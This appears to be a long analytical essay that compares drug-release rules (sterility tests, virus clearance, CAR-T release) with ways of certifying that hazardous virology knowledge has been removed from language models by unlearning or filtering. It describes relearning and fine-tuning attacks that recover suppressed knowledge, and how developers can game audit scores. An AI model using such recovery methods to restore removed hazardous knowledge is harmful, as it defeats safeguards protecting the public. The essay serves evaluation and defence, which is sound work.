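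Asking a model questions takes little effort, so a developer could ask thousands and try to apply the arithmetic for vials. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answer to 1,000 questions. Solving $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 0.003$, and the developer might claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of questions draw out dangerous knowledge.

The calculation should not be applied to a test of a model's knowledge, because it assumes a random sample from a definite population, such as a batch of vials. Nobody has a list of all possible questions to sample from, and test writers choose the topics they think of. The answers are also not independent. Fifty phrasings of one question may all succeed or fail together, so 1,000 questions could amount to a much smaller sample. Finally, a developer who has seen the questions may have tuned the unlearning until the model failed them, whereas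 a vial's contamination does not depend on whether the laboratory will open it.

Even an accurate figure of 0.3% would describe the wrong risk, because an attacker searches for gaps, while a patient receives a bad vial or tablet only by chance. The risk from an attacker depends on how much effort it takes to find the easiest gap, which an average over questions does not measure.

Annex 17's rule on conflicting evidence carries over well because it exists to stop people relying on a weak test. After the crashed unlearning run, for example, the rule would not let the developer release the model based on its answers to the hazard questions, no matter how many it got wrong. A developer would need much more to drop the test and release a model on its records alone.

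### Measurements that might predict removal

For real time release testing, Annex 17 requires measurements made during production to be "accurate predictors" of the finished product's properties. Steam sterilisation meets this standard unusually well. NHSScotland's *Scottish Health Technical Memorandum 2010* (2001) describes the process as well understood and says that simple physical measurements can normally confirm that the right conditions were achieved. Sterilisers that use chemicals such as formaldehyde also need microbiological tests.

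For unlearning, the obvious quantity to log is the loss on the forget set, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting that text. A developer can plot it at every step, much as an autoclave records temperature. But the loss depends only on the model's output, which suppression also makes worse. The models that Łucki and colleagues attacked did badly on biology questions until the attack recovered the knowledge without changing any weights. So a high loss could result from either removal or suppression, although a low loss would show that unlearning had failed.

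For data filtering, the natural candidate measure is recall, the share of dangerous documents that the filter catches. Recall looks like a log reduction. If the training text contains 100,000 dangerous documents, a filter with 99% recall leaves 1,000, which is a 2-log reduction.

With steam, however, an engineer knows the effect of a survivor, because one live microbe makes a vial non-sterile. The effect of 1,000 surviving documents depends on what they contain. A single clear one might teach a model the best temperature for growing a bacterium, while hundreds of fragments might not add up to a usable procedure. Recall is also hard to know, because developers estimate it on documents that somebody has already labelled. An article that uses a bacterium's former name could escape both the filter and the estimate. Even perfect recall would not guarantee that the knowledge stayed out, since the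 protein models that had never seen viral sequences were still cheap to retrain.

Researchers have started to look for better ways to predict the result of a relearning test, in which somebody trains an unlearned model further, within a stated budget, to see how much removed knowledge returns. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tries a score called J-Access, which estimates how accessible the supposedly forgotten knowledge still is before any attack. It compares the score with later recovery using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.35 for the amount of knowledge recovered and −0.70 for the number of training steps needed, so models with more accessible knowledge tended to recover it faster.

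The first figure hardly changed, from 0.35 to 0.33, when the researchers allowed for how well each model had seemed to forget and how useful it remained. The score therefore seems to pick up something that ordinary tests miss. But 0.35 is far too weak to justify releasing a model without a relearning test. The score also does not show which facts are likely to return, and a regulator would care a great deal whether a model had recovered some general microbiology or one critical step in making a weapon.

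*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.65, between recovery and a measure of how far unlearning had changed the model's internal structure on the target material. The experiment used 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. Larger changes went with more recovery, which makes the measure awkward to use as a release limit. In some versions unlearning had done almost nothing, so the measure barely moved and there was little lost knowledge to recover, which probably accounts for part of the correlation. A rule that favoured small changes would give these versions the best scores, although they still had the knowledge.

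A second measurement, taken on general material, identifies versions that recovered little after the attack because unlearning had damaged the whole model. These versions showed large changes on general material. Among the eight versions without such damage, the rank correlation was 0.68, but with so few models it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Versions treated with two established methods, RMU and Adaptive-RMU, regained about 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the target questions.

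Another approach compares the weights before and after unlearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total distance between the two sets of weights shows only how big the update was. It proposes measuring where the update fell, and predicts more resistance to relearning when the changes are concentrated on weights important for the forget set and avoid those important for everything else. This prediction fits Sondej and colleagues' finding that shallow unlearning tends to alter features shared with ordinary text. An auditor could calculate the measure from saved files without attacking the model.

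The same paper uses the principle to build more robust models as well as to assess them. That is sensible, but a developer who trains a model to score well on a measure can no longer treat the score as independent evidence. The score might improve without the removal improving, just as a temperature chart would improve if somebody warmed the sensor and left the bottles cold. An auditor would need to check such a model with a measure the developer had not optimised for.

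All three measurements also need the finished model, so they are evidence about the outcome and could not replace a release test as a temperature record does. They might become screening tests that take little compute, but researchers would still have to validate them against relearning attacks, and an attack shows only what one attacker recovered with one budget. A laboratory that validates a steam cycle has a firmer reference because it can see whether its spores grew.

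Even with a much better predictor, a developer would still need a track record. PIC/S considers a completely new product unlikely to qualify for parametric release, because one of the criteria is a period of satisfactory sterility tests. Each test is weak, but the evidence adds up over many batches. If a company has made 500 batches by the same process and found no growth in 20 vials from each, it has 10,000 clean vials, which would normally put the average contamination rate below about 0.03%. PIC/S makes an exception for a new product that is only a minor variation on an old one, and a developer might claim this exception for a slightly updated model that had gone through the same unlearning procedure. A new flagship model is a single batch with no such record.

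## Virus clearance, where removal is proved by adding a known contaminant

Companies make many modern medicines, including antibodies for cancer and arthritis, in vats of living animal cells, often from rodents. Rodent cells usually carry old retroviruses in their DNA, which can produce virus-like particles in the broth, and other viruses can get in from raw materials or staff. Enough steam to kill the viruses would also ruin the antibody, so the company has to purify the antibody out of the broth and show that no dangerous amount of virus came with it. A developer who has removed knowledge from a model needs to support much the same claim, which makes virus clearance the closest pharmaceutical parallel.

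The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q5A(R2) Guideline on viral safety evaluation of biotechnology products* (2023) sets out the rules that regulators and drug companies agreed through an international council, the ICH. Companies test the cells and raw materials, test the product at suitable stages, and measure how well the purification process clears viruses. Testing alone would be too weak, for the same reasons as a sterility test. If a litre of product contains 1,000 infectious particles, a one-millilitre sample will contain none 37% of the time, and some viruses do not grow in the laboratory's cells. Some past contaminations of biological products involved viruses that nobody had suspected were there. The company therefore adds a virus it can measure and finds out how much of it the process clears.

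### A small copy of the factory

Suppose the company purifies its antibody in three steps that might clear viruses. It holds the liquid in acid, runs it through a chromatography column and pushes it through a filter with very fine pores. Good manufacturing practice does not allow live virus to be brought into the factory, so a separate virology laboratory builds a scaled-down copy of each step. For the column, the laboratory matches the height of the packing, the flow rate, the buffers, the acidity and the temperature, and shows that yield and purity are comparable to those of the factory column. It may also run the scaled-down steps under worst-case conditions to find out whether they still clear viruses.

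The laboratory then spikes the liquid, which means adding a large amount of virus on purpose. The spike has to be small in volume, so that it does not dilute the product or change its chemistry. Before and after the step, a technician measures the titre, the concentration of infectious virus, for example by putting dilutions of the liquid on living cells and counting infections. If $v_1$ and $T_1$ are the volume and titre before the step, and $v_2$ and $T_2$ those after it, the reduction factor is

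$$R = \log_{10}\frac{v_1 T_1}{v_2 T_2}.$$

If 100 ml goes in at $10^7$ infectious units per ml and 200 ml comes out at $10^3$, the total falls from $10^9$ to $2 \times 10^5$, and $R$ is 3.7. Comparing the titres alone would give 4, but part of that fall is dilution. If the technician finds no virus afterwards, the laboratory calculates how much the test could have missed and reports the reduction as "at least" some figure.

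Virus can also lose infectivity through storage or dilution, so a control sample goes through the same handling without the treatment. The technician checks that the buffers are not toxic to the test cells, since that would distort the count. The European Medicines Agency generally expects at least two independent experiments for each step. The result is still fairly rough, because if each titre is accurate to within 0.5 log, the reduction factor is accurate only to within about 0.7 log.

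The company also has to explain how each step works. Acid inactivates virus, leaving the particles in the liquid but unable to infect, while a filter removes them. For inactivation, the laboratory takes samples at several times and plots how much infectious virus remains. For removal, it can look for the missing virus in the liquid that the step discards. Unlearning discards nothing that a developer could search for the missing knowledge. A little fine-tuning can reverse suppression, so a regulator should not accept it on the basis of its apparent similarity to inactivation.

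### Stand-ins for viruses nobody has found

Ideally the laboratory uses a relevant virus, one that the company has found in its cells or materials or could expect to find there. Some of these viruses do not grow well enough in a laboratory, so the company can instead use a "specific model virus", a closely related stand-in with similar physical and chemical properties. For rodent cells this is usually mouse leukaemia virus. Laboratories can grow and count it, whereas no infectivity test exists for the particles that hamster cells produce.

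Companies use non-specific model viruses to represent unknown contaminants. The European Medicines Agency generally expects results for at least three viruses with differing characteristics, and prefers ones that are hard to destroy. Several viruses are needed because each removal step exploits particular properties. Detergent, for example, dissolves the fatty envelope around some viruses, so a company that tested only enveloped viruses would greatly overestimate how well detergent works. Parvoviruses have no envelope, are very resistant and measure only about 20 nanometres across. A filter that stops them should also stop larger viruses, and companies may claim the parvovirus result for larger viruses without testing them.

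### Fifteen logs and one dose

The reduction factors for the separate steps add up. If the acid achieves 5 log, the column 4 and the filter 6, the process as a whole achieves 15. The European Medicines Agency illustrates what this means for a patient with a harvest that contains $10^6$ virus particles per ml, when one dose of medicine takes a litre of harvest to make:

$$\frac{10^6 \text{ per ml} \times 10^3 \text{ ml per dose}}{10^{15}} = 10^{-6} \text{ particles per dose}.$$

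If clearance is better than $10^{15}$, fewer than one dose in a million should contain a particle. Regulators accept up to $10^{-4}$ hamster-cell particles per dose, because years of study have shown that these particles do not infect anything.

The calculation needs a starting number, so it works only for viruses that the company can count in the harvest. For unknown viruses, the company only has to show that its process can clear a broad range of viruses, with no target figure. Language model developers are mostly in the same position as a company dealing with unknown viruses, since nobody can count the dangerous facts in a model before removal.

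Adding up log reductions can also mislead. The European Medicines Agency tells companies to ignore steps that achieve less than 1 log unless they can justify including them, and warns that adding steps with similar mechanisms may overstate the total. Suppose one virus particle in 10,000 sits inside a clump that neither acid nor detergent can reach. The laboratory tests each treatment on fresh virus, measures 4 log each time and reports a total of 8. In the factory, the detergent is applied to the clumped particles that survived the acid and removes none of them, so the true total is 4 log. This is why the agency recommends two steps that work in different ways and warns that inactivation curves often drop fast and then flatten.

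The makers of the first polio vaccine killed the virus with formaldehyde. To work out how long the treatment should last, they plotted the falling titre on a logarithmic scale and extended the straight line beyond the point where tests could detect surviving virus. At Cutter Laboratories in California in 1955, the real curve flattened instead of following the line, probably because clumped material shielded some of the virus. Several batches containing live virus were released, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten.

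Even in a well-run study, the added virus comes from a laboratory culture and may be purer or more clumped than virus that grew in the production cells, and so behave differently. As with steam sterilization, a log reduction also never reaches zero. The European Medicines Agency concludes that clearance studies help assure safety but do not establish it by themselves.

### Two hundred authors who never existed

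A developer can run the equivalent test on a language model by training it on invented facts, applying the removal procedure and measuring how much of that knowledge remains. Because the facts are invented, the developer knows every place where the model could have learned them. The developer also needs to compare the result with a model that was never trained on them, since even that model will guess some answers correctly.

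The best-known spike of this kind is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), for which GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. In a trial version, many of the authors were born in 1975 and wrote books with "echoes" or "shadows" in the title, which a model might have guessed. The researchers therefore gave GPT-4 a birthplace, birth year, genre and other details for each author. They fine-tuned two small models on the material, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies of the models on the remaining authors only.

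The comparison between a model and its control used a truth ratio for each question, which is the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer. The ratio is low when the model knows the answer. A statistical test then compared the two models' distributions of ratios. A p-value near 1 means the test detected no difference, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means it detected one.

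None of the four unlearning methods worked well. With two authors to forget, the p-value for Llama-2, the larger model, never rose above 0.01. With more authors, some versions became hard to distinguish from the control, but only after unlearning had damaged them badly. One answered a question about an author's career with a sentence that ended in "running running running".

A regulator should be wary of using this p-value as a release limit. A high value means only that the test detected no difference, so a developer could raise it by asking fewer questions, which makes a difference harder to detect. Virus studies avoid this problem because a less sensitive test lowers the reduction that the company can claim.

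### Eight hundredths of a bit

TOFU's test uses the probabilities that a model gives to answers, so it can miss suppressed knowledge. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked at the stream of numbers inside the model instead. They gave the same questions to a model before and after unlearning, and trained a simple classifier on each version's internal numbers to predict whether a question came from the forget set. By requiring the two classifiers to agree, they estimated the information that both versions hold, which they treat as residual knowledge. The information in the original model then splits into two parts:

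$$I(\text{original}) = I(\text{unlearned}) + I(\text{residual}).$$

The unit is the bit, and the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one. These are the results for a Llama model with eight billion weights:

| Method | Match with the control's outputs (1 is best) | Residual knowledge, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
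| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.002 |

SimNPO and RMU look equally good when judged by their outputs, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much knowledge in the model. Even RMU leaves about 40 times as much as retraining. Across several models and methods, residual knowledge also correlated with the success of later attacks. For fine-tuning attacks on Llama models, the correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a standard test of whether a model had trained on a text.

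The individual figures are probably less precise than they look. All five unlearning methods started from the same Llama model, so the unlearned and residual parts should add up to the same total for every method. In the published results they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU. That difference of 0.26 bits is much larger than RMU's entire residual part. The ranking is more believable, because the methods came out in the same order on two other model families.

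RMU's score may instead be low because the method scrambles a model's activations when the model meets the target material, and the classifiers depend on those activations. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that such classifiers do badly on RMU models even though people can still extract the knowledge with clever prompts. The audit also estimates only a minimum, and it measures whether the model recognises a question as part of the forget set, which is not quite the same as knowing the answer. RMU's 0.08 bits is therefore not a good reason to release a model, although a high score would be a good reason to reject one.

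Deeb and Roger define removal more strictly. Suppose a coin toss before training decided the answer to a question. Removal is complete if nobody could work out from the final weights how the coin landed. A model that always gives the wrong answer to a question with two possible answers fails this standard, because reversing its answers recovers the right ones. A developer who plants facts can actually choose them by coin toss.

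### Facts planted late come out easily

The models learned about TOFU's fictitious authors in a short fine-tuning run after the main training, called pretraining. A model learns virology during pretraining, and there is good evidence that this makes the knowledge harder to remove.

Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a Llama model on random names and birth years, made it unlearn the list, then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. Because the years were random, knowing some doesn't help a model guess others, so any real recovery must have come from the weights. As a check, they retrained a model that had never seen the list in the same way. It scored at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

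They expressed recovery as a share of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For two of the three unlearning methods, including gradient difference, recovery was below 35%, which is about what guessing would produce if the original knew nearly the whole list. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, recovery was at least 88% with every method. Even when the researchers applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought the dates back. Stronger unlearning here resembles longer treatment on the flat part of an inactivation curve, which kills hardly any more virus.

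Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar contrast in models that handle both pictures and text. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and applied the same unlearning to each. Performance on the planted items collapsed within one pass through the data, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. They suggest that unlearning a planted fact can undo the fine-tuning, because the model had weights without that fact a few hours earlier. No such earlier version exists for pretrained knowledge. They prove, under certain assumptions, that removing pretrained knowledge must also cause the loss of some other knowledge, and that the minimum loss grows faster than the amount forgotten.

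Their results also show how much the form of a test matters. After RMU, one model's accuracy at classifying the real targets from pictures fell from 75% to 5%, but its accuracy on text-only questions about the same targets fell only from 80% to 74%.

Virologists prefer stand-ins that are hard to remove, as steriliser engineers do with their spores. The usual planted-fact study has a serious flaw because facts added by fine-tuning are usually easier to remove than the knowledge they represent. It can therefore make a removal method look more effective than it is. Such a study can still disqualify a method, as it did with RMU, where the attack recovered a large share of the random birthdays. But a pass on facts planted this way is little evidence that a method can remove knowledge of virology.

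A better spike would go in during pretraining. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble*, using models with one and eight billion weights. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text, randomly assigning each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the planted material, and they also trained twin models without the insertions. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training text and did not measurably harm the models' general abilities. With 16 copies, the eight-billion-weight model could pick out missing details of an invented person almost perfectly when given the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the name.

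The timing of the spike matters. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. A developer who planted facts early and found none after unlearning might therefore credit the unlearning with a loss that had already happened. Testing the model just before the removal step as well as after it guards against this error, as the handling control does in virology.

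Real expertise is also more connected than a set of biographies. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) studies connections between facts by training very small models, with 31 million weights, entirely on artificial facts. One model holds six facts about each of 120,000 invented subjects, and in some versions one fact determines another. Iofinova and Alistarh found it relatively difficult to make a model forget a whole category of facts without badly damaging the rest. This suggests that removing a field of science could also be difficult. However, a virology laboratory has to show that its small column performs like the factory's, and nobody has shown that unlearning in a tiny model predicts unlearning in a large one.

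### Whether a residue grows back

A small amount of residual virus may be harmless, or it may multiply and cause disease, so a full assessment of a medicine considers the infectious dose. Residual knowledge in a language model can similarly grow back through further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that seemed to have forgotten the target material completely. About 24 steps of training on text with similar sentence patterns restored its knowledge almost to the original level. Training on text that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect, so an auditor who used only that kind of text would have underestimated how much knowledge remained.

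However, recovery does not always mean that knowledge had survived. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned the TOFU material on invented authors into multiple-choice questions and used some of them to train a model that had never seen the material. Its accuracy then rose on questions about authors not covered in that training, evidently because the invented authors had enough in common for some to give clues about others. Without a control, an auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

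The useful measure is therefore how much more of the knowledge an unlearned model regains with further training than a model that never had it learns. *UNO* (2025) measures this in image generators by giving an unlearned model and a retrained control the same 50 training steps. With the same unlearning methods, every unlearned model regained less than the control learned on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities. This difference between materials is a good argument for using several kinds of planted knowledge, as virologists use several viruses. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly argues for comparing the internal workings of unlearned and retrained models and checking whether the remaining differences look random or structured.

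An auditor also needs to know that the relearning test would find hidden knowledge if it were there. Deeb and Roger checked this by hiding some on purpose. They taught a model random birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change. They then suppressed the birthdays while allowing only the second half to change, so the knowledge had to be intact in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays from the same list quickly raised it to 83%. A relearning test must pass a check like this to be useful for certification, but passing is not quite enough, since some other method might hide each fact in a different place.

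None of these experiments establishes an amount of residue too small to grow back. The correlation between residual bits and successful attacks suggests that less residue is better, but it doesn't give a safe limit, so nobody can yet convert 0.08 bits into a measure comparable to particles per dose.

### Planting facts in the flagship

The European Medicines Agency lets drug companies reuse clearance results from similar products, instead of repeating the study for each new one, if they understand how the step works, which settings matter and whether the product could interfere. Detergent treatment qualifies for some viruses because its mechanism is well understood. A company that uses a filter to remove parvoviruses still needs at least one confirming run with the new product. Unlearning is much less well understood than either method, so a developer would need fresh evidence for every new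 model.

A developer could get some evidence of removal by planting invented facts in the flagship model itself, because they are harmless, whereas a company cannot add virus to the batch it sells. The developer could write 2,000 similar facts, plant 1,000 chosen at random during pretraining, and keep the rest out as a control, so it would not need a second flagship. After removal, the finished model should do no better on the planted facts than on the others, even after an attempt to retrain it on some of each.

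The statistics are sounder here than for a bank of hazard questions, because the developer has a complete list of the planted facts, but they are still much weaker than for viruses. Suppose that before removal the model scores 95% on four-option questions about planted facts and 25%, the guessing rate, on questions about facts that were not planted. With 1,000 questions of each kind, a gap of up to about four points after removal could be due to chance. The developer could therefore show at most that the gap had fallen from 70 points to about four, which is little more than 1 log, while an effective virus step achieves 4 log. Planting facts that are almost impossible to guess, such as random serial numbers, would allow a stronger result. If the model could produce none of 10,000 such numbers after retraining on other serial numbers, the reduction would be over 3 log.

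The same approach could test a data filter. The developer would add documents about an invented bacterium to the raw training text, some under its current name, some under a former name and some in translation, and count how many passed the filter. Before adding this reduction to the one from unlearning, the developer would need to check that the two steps fail in different ways. If the same search terms were used to build the filter and the forget set, an article that the filter missed would probably be missing from the forget set too, much as a clumped virus survives both acid and detergent.

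The hardest part would be choosing which facts to plant. Virologists know which properties make a virus hard to remove, so they can test a parvovirus and draw conclusions about larger viruses they never tested. Researchers have found a few properties that seem to affect how hard knowledge is to remove. Iofinova and Alistarh cite work by Krishnan and colleagues in which facts that appeared more often in training were harder to unlearn. But there is no accepted ranking from easy to hard, and no invented fact that is known to be harder to remove than the steps for making a pathogen. Until researchers find such a fact, a developer can show that a procedure removes the facts it planted, but has little basis for extending that result to dangerous knowledge.

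## Cell therapies made for one patient, where every batch is unique

Doctors treat some blood cancers with CAR-T therapy, in which a factory modifies a patient's own immune cells and sends them back for infusion. Each batch treats one person, and the factory could not make the same batch twice. Regulators still expect a validated process and a Qualified Person's certificate.

### From one patient's blood to one bag of cells

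At the hospital, a machine draws the patient's blood, keeps the white cells and returns the rest. Technicians at the factory pick out the T cells, a kind of white cell that kills infected cells, and stimulate them to divide. They then add a disabled virus carrying the gene for a chimeric antigen receptor (CAR), an artificial protein that makes a T cell attack any cell with a particular marker on its surface. The modified cells multiply for a week or so, often to hundreds of millions, and the technicians freeze them in a bag. The patient usually has a short course of chemotherapy to make room for the new cells, and then the hospital thaws and infuses them.

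The starting material for a CAR-T therapy is the patient's own T cells, which vary far more than a tablet maker's powders. One patient may have few T cells left after years of chemotherapy, and those may divide slowly, while another with the same disease may have plenty. A tablet maker can reject a poor drum of powder and order another, but a CAR-T manufacturer can only get cells from the patient, who is ill.

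Each batch may also yield only a single dose, so testing uses up cells the patient would otherwise receive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice specific to Advanced Therapy Medicinal Products* (2017), the EU's rules for gene, cell and tissue therapies, allow for cases where a company cannot run the release tests on the finished product. The company can then test an earlier stage of production, if it can show that the result is relevant to the final cells, or rely more heavily on process validation. It may also run extra tests after release, which come too late for that patient but add to the evidence about the process.

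A tablet maker keeps a packaged unit from every batch in case the batch has to be investigated later. The European Commission does not expect this for a patient's own cells, because the only unit goes into the patient. A photograph or copy of the label is enough for the batch record.

### Validating with somebody else's cells

The European Commission requires a company to show that its process keeps the finished cells within a stated range, despite the differences between patients. Three batches remain the default for validation, but a company can justify another number, for instance because the disease is so rare that it will only make a few batches. If it does less validation, it should compensate where possible with more testing during production.

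Patients can rarely spare cells for practice runs, so companies may use surrogate material, such as cells from healthy volunteers. The company has to assess how well the surrogate represents patients' cells, considering factors such as the donor's age and the part of the body the cells came from. Healthy cells probably make the process look better than it is, since they are likely to grow better than cells from somebody who has had several rounds of chemotherapy. For a treatment that repairs a genetic disorder in the patient's own cells, the European Commission suggests using the patient's cells to validate the genetic modification and a surrogate to validate the other steps.

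A surrogate can also be deliberately harsh. Staff check that they can work without letting microbes in by rehearsing the procedure with nutrient broth in place of the product and seeing whether anything grows. Broth feeds almost any microbe, so no growth is fairly strong evidence that none got in. Anyone who proposes to validate an unlearning method on a small model would have to say whether the small model is a harder test than the full-size one, like the broth, or an easier one, like cells from a healthy volunteer.

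When even surrogates leave gaps in the evidence, the company can validate concurrently, collecting the missing evidence from batches that patients receive. The European Commission allows this when cells are scarce or the benefit to patients strongly outweighs the risk. The company must still have enough data to conclude that each batch meets its criteria, and the Qualified Person must have the results before certifying the batch.

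The American equivalent is concurrent release of qualification batches, which the FDA's 2011 guidance allows only in rare cases. These include drugs that decay quickly, such as the radioactive tracers used in certain scans, and cell therapies fit this description. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, an FDA guidance finalised in May 2026 allows the agency to consider concurrent release for cell and gene therapies after it has licensed the product.

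### Infusing the cells before the results arrive

The standard sterility test takes about two weeks. A frozen CAR-T product can wait that long, although the patient may be getting worse. Some therapies use fresh cells that last only a day or two, so the European Commission lets companies release these products in stages. A designated person first reviews the production records, any available readings of microbes in the factory's air and whatever test results exist. The Qualified Person then gives an initial certification that allows the hospital to treat the patient. Final certification follows when the remaining results arrive.

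If the sterility test has not finished at release, the company has to tell the treating doctor. It also needs a written plan for what to do if a bad result arrives after the infusion, since nobody can recall the cells. The doctor could start antibiotics, for example.

CAR-T release partly resembles parametric release, because when a doctor infuses cells before the sterility culture is finished, the decision rests mostly on how the factory made them. Some specialists in sterility assurance have argued since 2022 that CAR-T release is already effectively parametric, but it differs in two ways. Steam-sterilised products can be released without a sterility test because an engineer can calculate how many microbes a measured cycle kills, whereas a CAR-T factory cannot sterilise living cells and has no such calculation. CAR-T batches also still undergo the sterility test. The result comes too late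 to stop the infusion, but it can change the patient's treatment and expose a fault in the process before the next patient's batch.

These rules are under revision, but the parts most relevant here are not. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of Part IV Guidelines* (2025) limits the revision to sterile manufacturing, where newer requirements for other injections have made the 2017 text outdated. The timetable set a draft for September 2026 and adoption for March 2027.

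### When the batch fails and the patient needs it

Suppose the specification requires at least 80% of the cells to be alive after thawing, and one patient's batch comes out at 74%. A tablet maker would destroy a batch that failed its specification. But this patient has run out of other treatments, may not survive until a second batch is ready, and might well benefit from the cells.

The European Commission allows the company to supply an out-of-specification batch if the patient would otherwise face an immediate and significant hazard, given the alternatives and the consequences of going without it. The treating doctor must request the batch. The company sends the doctor its evaluation of the risks, states clearly that the batch is out of specification, and records the doctor's acceptance. If the product is already on the market, the company must also inform the authority that supervises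 the release site.

Under the exception, the limit stays at 80% and the batch still fails it. Someone who knows the patient then decides whether a batch at 74% is better than no treatment.

The company must also investigate why each failed batch failed, and consider changing the process if the same problem keeps returning. The European Commission acknowledges that the cause may lie in the patient and not in the factory. That seems fair, but without a duty to investigate, companies would be tempted to blame the patient every time.

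### A gene editor for one child

In CAR-T therapy, the starting cells differ between patients, but the added gene is the same for everyone. Some newer treatments also change the active ingredient from patient to patient. A gene editor is a protein that alters DNA. A guide RNA, a short strand whose sequence matches the target, directs it to the right place. To treat another mutation, a laboratory can often keep the same editor and delivery particle and change only the guide.

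The best-known case is a baby called KJ, who was born with a faulty gene that left his liver unable to clear ammonia from his blood. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated him with a gene editor designed for his mutation. He had become ill enough to be listed for a liver transplant, and the FDA cleared the experimental plan after a week's review, according to *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026) from OTS, a society of researchers who work on such treatments.

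Since reviewing one desperate case in a week, the FDA has been trying to build a licensing system for such treatments. Its *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft from February, covers diseases where a known defect causes the illness and too few patients exist for a normal trial. The developer has to show that the treatment hit its target and that patients improved in a way the untreated disease would not explain. Versions with different guides can share one application if they correct the gene in the same way. The developer tests some of these versions in patients and, if the mechanism is well supported, can later add others for mutations that no trial participant had.

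The FDA's *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in the Development of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2026), a draft from June, describes what evidence from one gene-editing product can be reused for the next. It distinguishes knowledge that does not depend on the particular product, such as a laboratory method, from knowledge about what that product does, which is harder to reuse. The right-hand column below is an attempt to apply this distinction to unlearning.

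| Evidence | What an earlier gene-editing product can lend | Counterpart for unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Validation data, plus a check on anything the new guide might upset | Proof that a relearning test can find knowledge hidden on purpose |
| Release specification | Often the same list of tests and limits | The same list of attacks, budgets and limits |
| Process qualification | Data from the same process at the same site, which may justify fewer new batches | Earlier runs of the same unlearning code |
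| Potency | The method, but each product needs its own test | How much knowledge this model regains |
| Unintended effects | Study designs and software, and only sometimes the data | Damage to this model's other knowledge |

Two of the limits are strict. The FDA wants developers to study every combination of editor and guide in human cells that carry the mutation, even when the editor has worked many times before. Stability data from a similar product can support an early trial, but a company applying for a licence still needs long-term data on the product itself.

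Companies have asked the FDA to apply the June draft explicitly to other cell and gene therapies, according to *Industry asks FDA to expand prior knowledge guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026). On 27 October the agency published another draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (FDA, 2026), about applying for a licence and managing the product afterwards. *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that Beam Therapeutics, which develops gene editors, expects a new version to need about 10% of a full development package once the platform has a licence. This is the company's forecast about its own business, and no added version had yet been through review. All three FDA documents are non-binding drafts.

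A developer who has unlearned virology from one model and wants to do the same to the next could make a similar request, but it would be weaker. Biologists know that a guide RNA finds its target by pairing its letters with those of the DNA, and they can read the DNA afterwards to see whether the edit happened. Nobody can read a model's weights to check that a fact has gone. Without that check, earlier success shows only that the procedure worked on the earlier model, so the developer has to test the new model as thoroughly as the old one.

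### What a run of successes can prove

Three good batches, or three good unlearning runs, sound reassuring. To see how much they prove, suppose each run fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest failure rate that the results do not rule out at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

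| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A process that fails nearly two times in three would produce three successes in a row one time in twenty. After a larger number of runs, n, with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to $3/n$. One failure among 59 runs raises the bound from 5% to about 8%, and bringing it back down to 5% would take 93 runs in all, with no further failures.

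Regulators accept just three batches as enough because the company also has evidence from design experiments and later monitoring. A CAR-T maker that has treated 299 patients without a manufacturing failure has lowered the upper bound on its failure rate to 1%. Those batches can be counted together, although no two were alike, because the same process made them all. A developer of flagship models has no such series of repeated runs to add to.

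A few runs provide more information if the developer measures a quantity instead of recording a pass or a fail. Suppose three unlearning runs regain 2, 3 and 4 percentage points of accuracy more than a control after the same relearning attack, so the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. If such results follow a normal curve, a standard table gives a multiplier of 7.66 for three runs. The developer could then say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs would exceed the control by less than $3 + 7.66 \times 1$, or about 10.7 points. With ten runs and the same mean and spread, the multiplier is 2.91 and the limit falls to 5.9 points. Such a limit is much more useful than "below 63%", although three results cannot show whether it was reasonable to assume a normal curve.

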